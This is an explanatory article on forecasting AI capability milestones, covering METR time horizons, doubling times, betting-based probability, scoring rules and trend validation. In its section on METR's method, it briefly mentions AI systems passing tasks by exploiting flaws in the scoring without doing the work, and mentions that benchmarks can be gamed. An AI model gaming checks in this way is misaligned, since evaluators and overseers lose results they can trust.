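# Forecasting AI capability milestones without a stable pattern of progress

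## The forecasting problem and the terms it uses

Forecasting an AI capability milestone means stating how likely it is that an AI system will do a specified thing for the first time by a given date. Planners want such forecasts because preparation takes time. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) proposed that governments revise their slower scenarios once AI systems can complete multiweek software projects on their own. Most forecasting methods extend a past pattern into the future. AI progress has departed from past patterns more than once, so forecasters need to know what they can still rely on when a pattern might not continue. Part of the answer comes from game-theoretic probability, which rebuilds probability theory from betting games, and from online learning, the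 study of predictors that adjust after every outcome.

Suppose someone asks a forecaster in January 2026 when an AI system will first finish a software project that would take a skilled person a month. Forecasters usually start with the time horizons recorded by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated chance of success, usually 50%. The doubling time is the calendar time it takes for the best measured time horizon to double.

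METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how evaluators estimate a horizon. They time skilled people on software tasks, or estimate the time where they have no reliable measurement. They then fit a curve to show how the AI system's chance of success changes as the tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the system works.

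METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which came out at the end of that January, put the best system on its list, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes. A working month of 160 hours is 30 times as long, which makes about 4.9 doublings. The forecast is then one line of arithmetic:

arrival date = starting date + doubling time × log₂(target length ÷ current length)

The doubling time is difficult to choose because it depends on the year in which the fit begins. METR found a doubling time of 196 days when it fitted all the systems since 2019, 131 days when it started from 2023 and 89 days when it started from 2024. Counting from the release of Opus 4.5 in late November 2025, these give forecast dates for the month-long project of July 2028, August 2027 and February 2027 respectively. With the same formula and target, changing the start year moves the forecast by up to 17 months.

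Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, had answered a closely related question on 14 January. Her median forecast for the best time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. METR then estimated the time horizon of the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, though this was a loose estimate with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By early March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, thought her January forecast was much too conservative and guessed that the year would end above 100 hours. METR's next big update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, followed on 20 November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reported from it that the newest systems finish tasks of about a work week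 and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. A 40-hour work week matches the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast and is well short of her March guess, though December was still to come and METR had changed its tasks in between. So even a well-placed forecaster with the best available data was too low in January and probably too high in March.

### What a trend forecast assumes

The simplest assumption behind a forecast is a stable distribution, meaning that the same fixed chance mechanism produces past and future outcomes. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025), a tutorial on sequential prediction, illustrates this with a basketball player's free throws. Someone who uses the player's past success rate as the chance of making the next shot calculates that rate and also assumes that whatever produces the shots will stay the same. Anyone can calculate the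 rate from any string of hits and misses, but no statistic of the shots so far can confirm the assumption.

Time horizons have no stable distribution in this sense, since they keep climbing. Trend forecasters instead assume a stable growth rate. On this assumption, the logarithm of the best time horizon rises along a straight line, and the scatter around the line keeps the same size and shape. As Sarma and colleagues put it, trend extrapolation "assumes continuity", so it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

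Error bars do not solve this problem. METR repeatedly resampled the tasks and test runs to get an interval of 107 to 161 days for its 131-day doubling time. The interval therefore reflects uncertainty from the sample of tasks and runs, but not the possibility that the pace changes. The 89-day doubling time that METR found from 2024 onwards falls outside it.

There are also specific reasons to doubt that each doubling takes the same effort. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises in step with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so getting from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Cotra suggests that doublings could become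 easier for very long tasks, because a month of software work usually splits into pieces that different people can do in parallel. Systems that reliably handle 80-hour tasks might therefore be able to make headway on projects of any size, though she thinks this probably won't fully work. Future doublings may be harder or easier than past ones, and we can't tell which from the fitted line.

Without a stable rate of progress, a forecaster has no basis for any statement of the form "there is an 80% chance that the date falls in this range". Having more data no longer reliably helps, because older measurements may describe a process that has ended. The forecaster still has the record of past forecasts and their outcomes, along with whatever can be proved about that record by arithmetic alone.

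### Three settings

How much a forecaster can prove depends on how much they assume about what produces the outcomes, so it helps to distinguish three settings.

When the distribution is known, as with dice and lotteries, the forecaster has a probability for every possible history in advance and only has to look up the right one as events unfold. No one disputes that the distribution for AI milestones is unknown.

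When the distribution is partly known, the forecaster assumes the form of the mechanism and estimates its parameters from the data. The straight line with an unknown slope is one example, and a more cautious model whose slope may change occasionally is another. Most applied statistics is done in this setting. Its theorems show that if the assumed form is right, the estimates approach the true values and the ranges contain the outcome as often as they should.

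In the third setting, the outcomes form an arbitrary sequence, and the forecaster assumes nothing about where they come from. Perdomo and Recht allow sequences in which the past and future are unrelated, and outcomes that someone picks after seeing the forecast. AI outcomes can also depend on forecasts, and Sarma and colleagues list this effect among the limitations of current methods. A model that treats outcomes as dice rolls can't represent it.

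A forecaster can use the same METR measurements in any of these settings, which differ in what the forecaster assumes. Weaker assumptions support weaker conclusions. A forecaster who assumes the straight line holds gets a probability for a date, while one who assumes nothing gets a bound on how badly a long run of forecasts can turn out by some stated measure.

People have long disputed whether an event such as a milestone has a probability at all. Shafer (2007), in *Game-Theoretic Probability and Defensive Forecasting*, recalls that Keynes, Fisher and Kolmogorov all held that some events have no numerical probability. The first month-long software project by an AI seems a plausible example, because it will happen only once. Shafer replies that anyone can predict an event probabilistically once it has a place in a series over time, "at least with respect to that series". That qualification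 matters a great deal, because the series a forecaster can actually practise on consists of quarterly measurements and smaller milestones.

### The prediction game

Game-theoretic probability replaces the chance mechanism with a game. Each round consists of one forecast followed by its outcome. The sceptic starts the game with a capital of 1, and Shafer sets out each round as follows.

1. Any new information becomes public, such as a model release or a benchmark result.
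2. The forecaster states a probability *p* for the event.
3. The sceptic buys *s* tickets at a price of *p* each. A ticket pays 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The sceptic may also sell tickets, in which case *s* is negative, or sit the round out.
4. The outcome *y* becomes known: 1 if the event happened, 0 if not. The sceptic's capital changes by *s* × (*y* − *p*).

The sceptic must never risk bankruptcy, whatever the outcome. Beyond that there are no restrictions on the bets.

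Suppose a forecaster is asked every quarter whether the best measured time horizon will at least double before the quarter ends, and this quarter the forecaster says 20%. A sceptic who thinks this is too low buys two tickets at 0.2 each. The sceptic's capital rises from 1 to 2.6 if the horizon doubles and falls to 0.6 if it doesn't. A sceptic who thinks 20% is too high sells one ticket instead, and ends the quarter with 0.2 if the horizon doubles and 1.2 if it doesn't. Because sceptics may not risk bankruptcy, they can buy at most five tickets or sell at most 1.25.

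The sceptic's capital is a running measure of how badly the forecasts have done. Shafer traces the idea to Jean Ville, a French mathematician who proved in 1939 that if the stated probabilities are the true ones, a betting strategy has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying its starting capital by 20. Ville also proved the converse, that for any event with a probability of 1 in 20 or less, some strategy multiplies its capital at least twentyfold whenever the event occurs. Winning a large multiple of the starting capital is therefore equivalent to observing an event that the forecaster considered improbable, so a betting test can count winnings as evidence against a forecast or a hypothesis.

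Ville's gambler bet against a full probability distribution. In the version that Shafer developed with the computer scientist Vladimir Vovk, the forecaster only has to name a price for the current round. The forecaster can choose it by any method, without committing to what the price would have been if earlier rounds had gone differently. This suits AI forecasting, where people revise their models after every large release. The forecaster can also take the sceptic's betting rule into account when choosing *p*, and defensive forecasting makes use of this.

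### Guarantees for every sequence

A worst-case guarantee is a bound on a forecaster's error that holds for every possible sequence of outcomes. A deliberately crude rule from Perdomo and Recht achieves one by forecasting 0 in the first round and the previous round's outcome in every later round. If the outcomes are 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, the forecasts are 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. The average forecast is 0.4 and the average outcome is 0.6, a gap of 0.2. For any sequence, this gap is at most 1 divided by the number of rounds, because the forecasts are the outcomes shifted by one round, so the two totals can differ only by the last outcome.

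Five yes-or-no outcomes have 32 possible combinations, and the bound holds for all of them. Textbooks often present such results as a contest with a hostile opponent who knows the forecasts and picks the outcomes, because this is a convenient way to make sure that the proof overlooks no case. The result does not depend on such an opponent existing. Vovk (2006), in *Defensive forecasting and competitive on-line prediction*, notes that the player who settles the outcomes, called Reality in the theory, need not follow any strategy.

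The example also shows that a rule can meet its guarantee and still forecast badly. The rule got three of the five rounds flatly wrong, but its bound concerned only averages. Vovk cites a sequence due to the statistician A. P. Dawid, in which the event happens exactly when the forecaster gives it less than a 50% chance. Every deterministic forecasting rule has such a sequence, on which it is on the wrong side in every round. No method can therefore guarantee accurate forecasts, so a worst-case guarantee has to be about something more modest, such as agreement between probabilities and frequencies, or performance compared with a rival.

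### Measures of a forecast

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of 20 events a 30% chance, about 6 of them happen. Readers can then use the stated probabilities without adjusting them. But a calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. If the time horizon doubles in half of all quarters, a forecaster who says 50% every time is calibrated, but the forecasts don't show which quarters are more likely to have a doubling.

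The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, and lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Forecasting 50% every time gives a score of 0.25 whatever happens, and no forecaster scores better than that against Dawid's sequence.

Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, measured in nats, and again lower is better. The same 80% forecast scores 0.22 nats if the event happens and 1.61 if it does not. The two scores differ most on events that the forecaster had nearly ruled out. If such an event happens, a forecast of 1% gets a Brier score of 0.98 and a forecast of 0.1% gets 0.998. Their log losses are 4.6 and 6.9 nats, and a forecast of 0% has an infinite log loss. For milestones that may come much earlier than anyone expects, the choice of score therefore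 determines how large the penalty for overconfidence is.

Regret is the forecaster's total loss minus the total loss of whichever rival in a stated set did best in hindsight. If a forecaster's squared errors over ten rounds add up to 2.1 and those of the best of three rival models add up to 1.8, the regret is 0.3. Regret is the natural target when outcomes are arbitrary, because a sequence that is hard for the forecaster to predict may well be hard for the rivals too. But low regret is less informative when the rivals are poor, and Perdomo and Recht stress that nobody can guarantee in advance that the best rival will fit the data. If every rival model assumes that time horizons double every 196 days when they actually double every 110, a forecaster can have almost no regret and still predict milestones much too late.

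For the month-long project, the forecaster first defines which projects count and what counts as finishing one, then tests whether the past rate still holds. If it is in doubt, the forecaster can use methods that keep probabilities calibrated on any sequence, that shift weight between rival models as the best one changes, and that set ranges for the next measurement when errors drift. The guarantees of all these methods hold over many rounds, but the milestone occurs only once, so the forecaster has to work out how much of each guarantee applies to a single date. The forecast then needs an allowance for jumps, which are results that had little or no probability under the forecasts in use. Scoring comes last because it requires outcomes, and the forecaster needs a record of scores to judge how far to trust the next date.

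## Turning a milestone into a question that can be settled

People can score a forecast only if they agree afterwards on whether the event happened. They may disagree about AI milestones because evaluators revise their tests. Suppose someone had asked in July 2025 whether any AI system would reach a time horizon of three hours by the end of August. METR measured OpenAI's GPT-5 that August at 138 minutes, so the answer was no. When METR moved to its Time Horizon 1.1 tasks in January 2026, it put the same system at 214 minutes, which would have made the answer yes.

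In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) notes that a benchmark score depends on the test version, the prompting and tools, the computing budget, the scorer and the date, as well as on the AI system. The score can therefore change while the system's abilities stay the same. To prevent this from deciding the outcome of a forecast, the forecaster writes down the capability, the test and its version, the permitted tools and budget, the threshold, the date and the judge.

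### How METR estimates a time horizon

Version 1.1 of METR's test has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, typically with about four attempts per task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three successful attempts take 1, 2 and 4 hours, the geometric mean is 2 hours. For the 29% of tasks without usable timings, METR relies on an expert's estimate.

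The people METR times start each task without background knowledge, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code would often be faster. Each task is a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide them up.

Each AI system then attempts every task several times, usually six to eight, within a limit on time and on the amount of text it may process. Every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Reviewers check suspicious passes in case the system exploited a flaw in the scoring without doing the work. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve for each system:

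ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* × log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes. A higher *α* means a more capable system, and *β* determines how fast success falls with each doubling of task length. At *p* = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2 to the power *α* ÷ *β*. If a system has a 50% horizon of 320 minutes and *β* is 0.6, the curve gives it an 81% chance on a one-hour task, a 28% chance on a 16-hour task, and an 80% chance on a task of about 64 minutes.

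Two parameters determine the whole curve, so METR doesn't measure the 80% horizon separately. Thomas Kwa pointed out in a note for METR (2026) that a system's 80% horizon can fall when it gets better at tasks it usually fails, because the extra successes flatten the curve. A question about reliable performance should therefore not rely on the fitted 80% figure alone.

A 50% horizon also doesn't mean an even chance on each task of that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. In 83% of cases, all of a system's attempts at a task ended the same way, whereas a statistical model that treats attempts as independent predicts about 60%. Repeating attempts therefore adds less information than adding tasks, and there have never been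 many tasks near the frontier. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) noted that METR had only 14 tasks in the range of 1 to 4 hours, where the best systems of 2025 were. The topics of these tasks were public, so a developer could train for them, perhaps without meaning to.

### How the test has changed

The first version, from March 2025, had 170 tasks. For version 1.1, METR added 73, removed 15 and revised 53. The removals and revisions mostly dealt with confusing descriptions, faulty scoring and tasks that a system could pass by a trick. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of the 31. Horizons generally fell for older systems and rose for newer ones. They fell by 57% and 35% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5.

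METR also replaced the software that runs the tests. On the original tasks, the new software changed the estimate for OpenAI's o3 from 94 minutes to 78 and the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 122 minutes to 164. The intervals around these estimates are wide, and METR attributes most of the overall change between versions to the new tasks and to chance. Still, if a forecasting question were whether Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimate exceeds 150 minutes, the answer would be no with the old software and yes with the new.

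An error in the curve fitting caused another revision. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

By then the tasks were also becoming too easy. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the 1.1 suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best systems passed almost everything. With so few failures, it is hard to tell where the curve crosses 50%. On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its list and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on these tasks. Cotra's January forecast put well over half of its probability above that limit, so she could have been exactly right without anyone being able to confirm it with version 1.1.

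Kinniment and colleagues introduced new tasks in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. Some of the new tasks require judgment. METR staff considered none of the AI evaluations designed by AI systems useful, and AI systems did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The work-week reading comes from this update and the 320-minute reading from the older tasks, so a line between them also includes the effect of changing the test.

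### The month-long project as a question

A forecaster writing in December 2026 could turn the month-long software project into the following question.

| Detail | Wording |
|---|---|
| Capability | Completing software tasks that take a skilled person without background knowledge 160 hours and that don't split into independent pieces |
| Test and version | METR's task suite of 20 November 2026 |
| Tools and budget | METR's usual agent software and limits, with no human help during an attempt |
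| Threshold | A 50% time horizon of at least 160 hours, by METR's point estimate |
| Date | The system is publicly available by 30 June 2027, and METR publishes its estimate by 30 September 2027 |
| Judge | METR's first published figure, whatever corrections follow |

The threshold row specifies a point estimate because the intervals are so wide. If the threshold had been 10 hours, Claude Opus 4.6 would have met it by its point estimate of about 12 hours but not by the lower end of its interval, 5.3 hours. Either rule works if the forecaster picks one beforehand.

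There are two dates because METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a system and sometimes takes much longer to publish. The judge row covers corrections. If METR first reported 170 hours and later cut the figure by 20% to 136, two honest people without a rule could settle the question differently.

The question also needs a rule for missing or unusable readings. METR doesn't measure every system, and in 2026 its results page listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as recent systems without a time horizon. If METR measures no new system in time, withdraws the suite, or warns that readings near 160 hours are unreliable, it makes sense to cancel the question. Counting it as a no would reward forecasters who expected slow progress merely because of a gap in the measurements. Even with this rule, METR might measure some systems and skip the best one, so forecasters also have to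 predict what METR will choose to test.

### A ladder of thresholds

This question has a single outcome, which can't show whether a forecaster is any good. Asking the same question at several thresholds and dates gives more outcomes to score. The probabilities in this ladder of questions are invented, but the 50% for 160 hours by the end of June is based on the reported pace of one doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, the two doublings from November's work-week reading of 40 hours to 160 hours would take until late June.

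| Threshold | 31 March 2027 | 30 June 2027 | 30 September 2027 | 31 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 hours | 65% | 90% | 95% | 97% |
| 160 hours | 10% | 50% | 78% | 88% |
| 320 hours | 1% | 12% | 45% | 68% |

Writing the forecasts out like this makes contradictions easier to see. Consistent probabilities can't fall from left to right, because a system that qualifies by March also qualifies by June, or rise from top to bottom, because any system that reaches 160 hours has passed 80. The differences between neighbouring cells are also forecasts. For example, this forecaster gives a 28% chance that a system first reaches the 160-hour threshold in the third quarter.

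Suppose the best qualifying system has a horizon of 95 hours at the end of March and 150 at the end of June. The answers for both dates are then yes, no and no. The average Brier score is 0.04 for March and 0.09 for June, and nearly all of the June penalty comes from the 50% forecast for 160 hours. The 150-hour reading is only 6% below that threshold, which is far less than METR's measurement error. The forecaster should also keep the readings, because yes-or-no answers don't record how close they were to the threshold.

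The 12 cells also contain much less evidence than 12 unrelated questions. Unrelated yes-or-no questions could turn out in 4,096 ways, but the table has only 35 possible patterns, because the best reading at each date settles the whole column and the best reading never goes down. One surprising system in February could decide most of the table at once. To get more evidence, the forecaster revises the remaining columns and adds a new one after each quarter, so every reading tests a fresh set of forecasts.

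The lower thresholds test the forecaster's view of how fast METR's readings rise. But a forecaster who is right about every threshold could still be wrong about whether a reading of 160 hours means that an AI system can do a real month-long project.

### How much the record can support

Costa planned to forecast milestones from past events but concluded that the public record could not support this without strong extra assumptions. The resulting audit covers 62 selected AI systems up to 12 August 2026. Some forecasters would rather tie progress to training compute than to the calendar, since developers may speed up or slow down their spending. This requires systems with both a compute estimate and a time horizon, and Costa found seven. All 35 open-weight systems had compute estimates, but METR had not measured the time horizon of any of them. Of the 27 closed systems, METR had measured 26,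 but 19 had no compute estimate.

Costa also compared versions 1.0 and 1.1 of METR's test on seven systems that both versions had measured. If the new version had made every horizon longer or shorter by the same percentage, the slope of the new log horizons against the old ones would be 1. The estimate was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. At that slope, a tenfold gap between two systems on the old version becomes a 16-fold gap on the new one, so a forecaster who moves a ladder to a new suite can't convert the thresholds by multiplying them all by one number. Seven systems are too few to estimate the slope precisely, and Costa calculates that it would take about 31 to reliably detect a slope that differs from 1 by 10%.

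The record also depends heavily on one source. In the audit, 52 of the 71 quantitative results (73.2%) came from METR's Time Horizon 1.1 programme. These results share tasks, scoring and curve fitting, so a mistake in any of these could affect all of them, as the curve-fitting error did. A forecaster can reduce this risk by adding thresholds from tests that other organisations run.

Two reanalyses from the autumn of 2026 tested METR's assumptions. Fithian replaced the straight line relating task difficulty to the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve shared by all the systems. He fitted each model to four-fifths of the task families at a time and predicted the results on the remaining fifth. The flexible curve predicted better on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, where difficulty hardly rises with human time, and the two methods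 nearly agreed for the strongest systems. A small improvement in ability would have been enough to pass thresholds of 4, 8 and 16 minutes. Fithian sees no reason why much longer tasks, such as those of 80 or 160 hours, should follow the straight line.

METR's method also treats the human times as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for the uncertainty in them and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but the horizons were less certain. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 160 hours could correspond to a true one of about 70 to 370 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, a shift of that size moves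 the date of a milestone by more than four months. Giving the harder tasks to stronger people could also distort the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had done this.

### What the numbers mean

Some critics doubt that a better estimate would help. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that AI capability has no interval scale, meaning one on which every unit represents the same amount of improvement, as every degree Celsius represents the same change in temperature. A small gain in a benchmark score might reflect a large gain in what a system can do, or the reverse. On this view, benchmarks can rank systems but can't show how much better one is than another or whether progress is speeding up.

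This objection is weaker against a threshold question than against a trend line. To settle whether a system has passed 160 hours, a judge only needs to tell whether its reading is above or below that mark. The forecaster runs into Lewis's problem earlier, when extending a trend line to choose a probability. If the trend fails, the question is still sound, and the forecast will rightly score badly.

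*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) raises a more practical problem by comparing benchmark-based horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal AI use. The benchmark-based horizons are themselves estimates, converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For the same models at 80% success, Naam puts the benchmark-based horizon at 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best systems at the start of September, Naam's reconstruction gives 26.7 hours, while the companies' figures work out to roughly 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

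Part of this gap may come from using the 80% level. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80% horizons are too long by roughly a factor of ten, because tasks of equal length vary in difficulty and the hard ones reduce reliability more than the easy ones improve it. If the same correction applies to Naam's converted figures, the gap for the same models shrinks to about three- or fourfold. Some of the rest could come from impossible requests, an objection Naam also discusses. If more than a fifth of the requests at every length were impossible, even a perfect system would have no 80% horizon.

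Still, much of the gap is probably real, and METR's own work supports this. METR says that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks. In a study in METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed a well-known benchmark's automatic tests.

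Whether the gap is constant matters most for a forecast. A constant factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at 3.6 months each, the capability would reach real work about 18 months after it reached the benchmark, and a forecaster could add that delay to the METR date. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark projections did. If that continues, the delay will keep growing and no fixed correction will work. Four months of data from one company are not enough to tell whether it will.

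Forecasters still have good reasons to use METR's measure. METR fits each system's curve without using its release date, so the method does not build in the rise in horizons. A reply to shash42 argues that the case for exponential progress rests on six years of measurements and similar trends in other datasets, and much less on the few tasks near the frontier. Fithian estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, the results almost matched METR's horizons. So the series seems to track something consistent, even where the label in hours is doubtful. Transformer's critique, *Against the METR graph*, quotes the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, as calling the measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Costa searched 56 further sources for other ways to measure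 progress and found many useful additions, but no single number that could replace METR's.

A planner who cares about real projects should therefore forecast a second question alongside the ladder of METR thresholds. It could be whether, by 31 December 2027, an AI system will work from a written specification, without human help, to build software that independent developers had estimated beforehand would take 160 hours or more, and whether at least two of three experienced maintainers will accept the result. This kind of question is expensive to settle and rarely resolves, so the forecaster has to practise on the METR thresholds. The two questions should get separate probabilities. A forecaster who gives 88% to the METR threshold by that date and 40% to the accepted project shows how much of the benchmark result they expect to carry over to real projects.

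## Testing whether the past trend still holds

The ladder of thresholds assigns a 50% chance to a 160-hour reading by the end of June 2027 because METR's latest doubling time is 3.6 months. Before relying on a pace like this, a forecaster can check how well the same kind of trend would have predicted past readings. After the forecast is published, a sceptic can bet against the trend as new readings arrive.

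### Predicting later data from earlier data

A flexible enough curve fits almost any past, so a good fit is weak evidence that a trend will continue. Expanding-window validation is a harder test. The forecaster fits a curve to the early data only, predicts the later data and records the errors. The forecaster then adds the next observation, refits and predicts again, repeating this until the data run out. Each prediction uses only data from before the outcome, as a real forecast does.

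In METR's version 1.1 data, GPT-4 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of 60 minutes in February 2025. A straight line through the logarithms of these two readings has a doubling time of 174 days. It predicts 74 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 115 minutes for GPT-5 in August, but METR measured 121 and 214. Adding o3 and refitting shortens the doubling time to 159 days and raises the prediction for GPT-5 to 157 minutes, which is still too low. Two or three points are far too few for a serious fit, so this example only illustrates the method. But if predictions keep missing in the same direction even after refitting, the pace may have changed.

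### Eight curves and four measures

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, applied this method to four measures of capability: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several maths benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark. The group fitted eight curves to each measure.

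| Curve | How the pace of progress behaves |
|---|---|
| Straight line | Stays constant |
| Reasoning split | Constant for each of two groups, reasoning models and other models |
| Piecewise line | Constant, or changes once at a date chosen to fit the data |
| Log-augmented line | Rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | Rises as a power of time |
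| Exponential | Rises by a constant percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | Becomes infinite at a finite date |

Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem in writing before answering. OpenAI released an early one, o1-preview, in September 2024.

Each curve started with at least four or five observations. For the time horizons, the first window ended in January 2024. Epoch AI then calculated the root-mean-square error for the next observation and for all observations within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It had decided in advance to focus on the six-month error, because six months is far enough ahead to be a real forecast and the data allow few longer ones.

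On three of the four measures, Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023 onwards. Fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions across these three. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved roughly two to three times as fast. The conclusion held when Epoch AI used only record-setting systems, only the main releases of three large developers, or daily values, which prevent frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

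WeirdML V2 was the exception, because a single straight line predicted its results best. It gives systems only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not focused on in recent training. But the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a real break in the trend. The measures that did speed up mostly cover programming and maths, where a computer can check the answers, so the faster pace may not apply to work that needs human judgment.

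The winning curve also relies on some hindsight. In January 2024 nobody could have fitted a separate line to reasoning models, because METR's list didn't include any yet. Expanding-window validation keeps later data out of each fit, but the people who decide which curves to try have already seen that data.

Epoch AI could not settle on one growth rate either. It dropped observations one at a time, or in blocks for the daily data, and kept every curve that did better than the best overall curve in at least 5% of these trials. For each of the three measures, several other upward-bending curves did about as well as the best overall curve.

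This near-tie matters more for milestones that are further away. Suppose the best horizon is 40 hours and the next doubling takes 110 days. If every doubling takes 110 days, the horizon reaches 160 hours after 220 days. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it reaches 160 hours after 209 days, which is 11 days sooner. The gap grows to 100 days for a horizon of 1,280 hours, and after about three years the curve with shrinking doubling times would reach an infinite horizon. The two curves are hard to tell apart when errors are as large as six months, but this is much less of a problem when forecasting the month-long project than when forecasting a project of several years.

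### New systems and new tasks

In under two years, METR's published doubling times have fallen from about seven months to 3.6 months, partly because progress sped up and partly because the test changed.

The seven-month doubling time comes from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), published in March. In August, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 135 days for 2025 so far, 185 for 2024 and 210 for the longer record. The post describes progress in 2025 as probably somewhat faster than before, but without any very large jumps. Greenblatt had considered an eight-hour horizon by then a serious possibility, but GPT-5 reached about two and a quarter hours.

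When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, it calculated doubling times on both the old and the new ones.

| Fit starts in | Original tasks | Version 1.1 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

On the original tasks, moving the start of the trend from 2019 to 2024 shortens the doubling time from 196 days to 109, making the pace 1.8 times as fast. Switching to the new tasks while keeping the 2024 start makes it about 1.2 times as fast again. Most of the speed-up therefore appears on the original tasks. The comparison is imperfect because METR re-measured only 14 of its 33 systems on the new tasks and used old readings for the earliest ones. METR also thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two columns measure slightly different things.

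In February, METR added new systems and updated its method. According to the newsletter *AGI Progress Journal*, the doubling time from 2023 onwards then became 123 days (interval 100 to 149). The newsletter's own estimate, from the last six months of data, was 45.5 days. At that pace, horizons would grow about 260-fold in a year. An estimate from a short window picks up a change quickly, but a couple of unusual systems can largely determine it.

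Faisal reported a November figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days. It combines new systems with another new set of tasks, so it can't be compared directly with the February figure. It also falls well inside February's interval. The drop from 123 days to 110 is therefore not, on its own, evidence that progress sped up again during 2026.

### A forecast that looked too low by February

Cotra's January 2026 forecast shows how much the choice of pace can matter. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. At that pace, the best horizon would reach somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised her median to 24 hours because the recent pace might have been faster.

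The horizon needed to double every 185 days to get from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes to 24 hours by the end of the year. To reach 40 hours, her 80th percentile, it needed to double every 138 days. Two weeks later METR published a shorter doubling time of 131 days, which leads to about 45 hours. She had therefore allowed for a lot of variation around the old pace but gave less than a 20% chance to the pace METR was about to report.

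Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Its reading of about 12 hours was only one doubling short of Cotra's median forecast, with almost eleven months to go. The reading was weak evidence by itself, because the lower end of its interval, 5.3 hours, was no higher than the reading for Opus 4.5. Cotra also looked at the individual tasks. Of 19 software tasks that take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, four of them reliably. AI agents had also built a web browser and a C compiler from very precise specifications, work that would have taken a person weeks or months.

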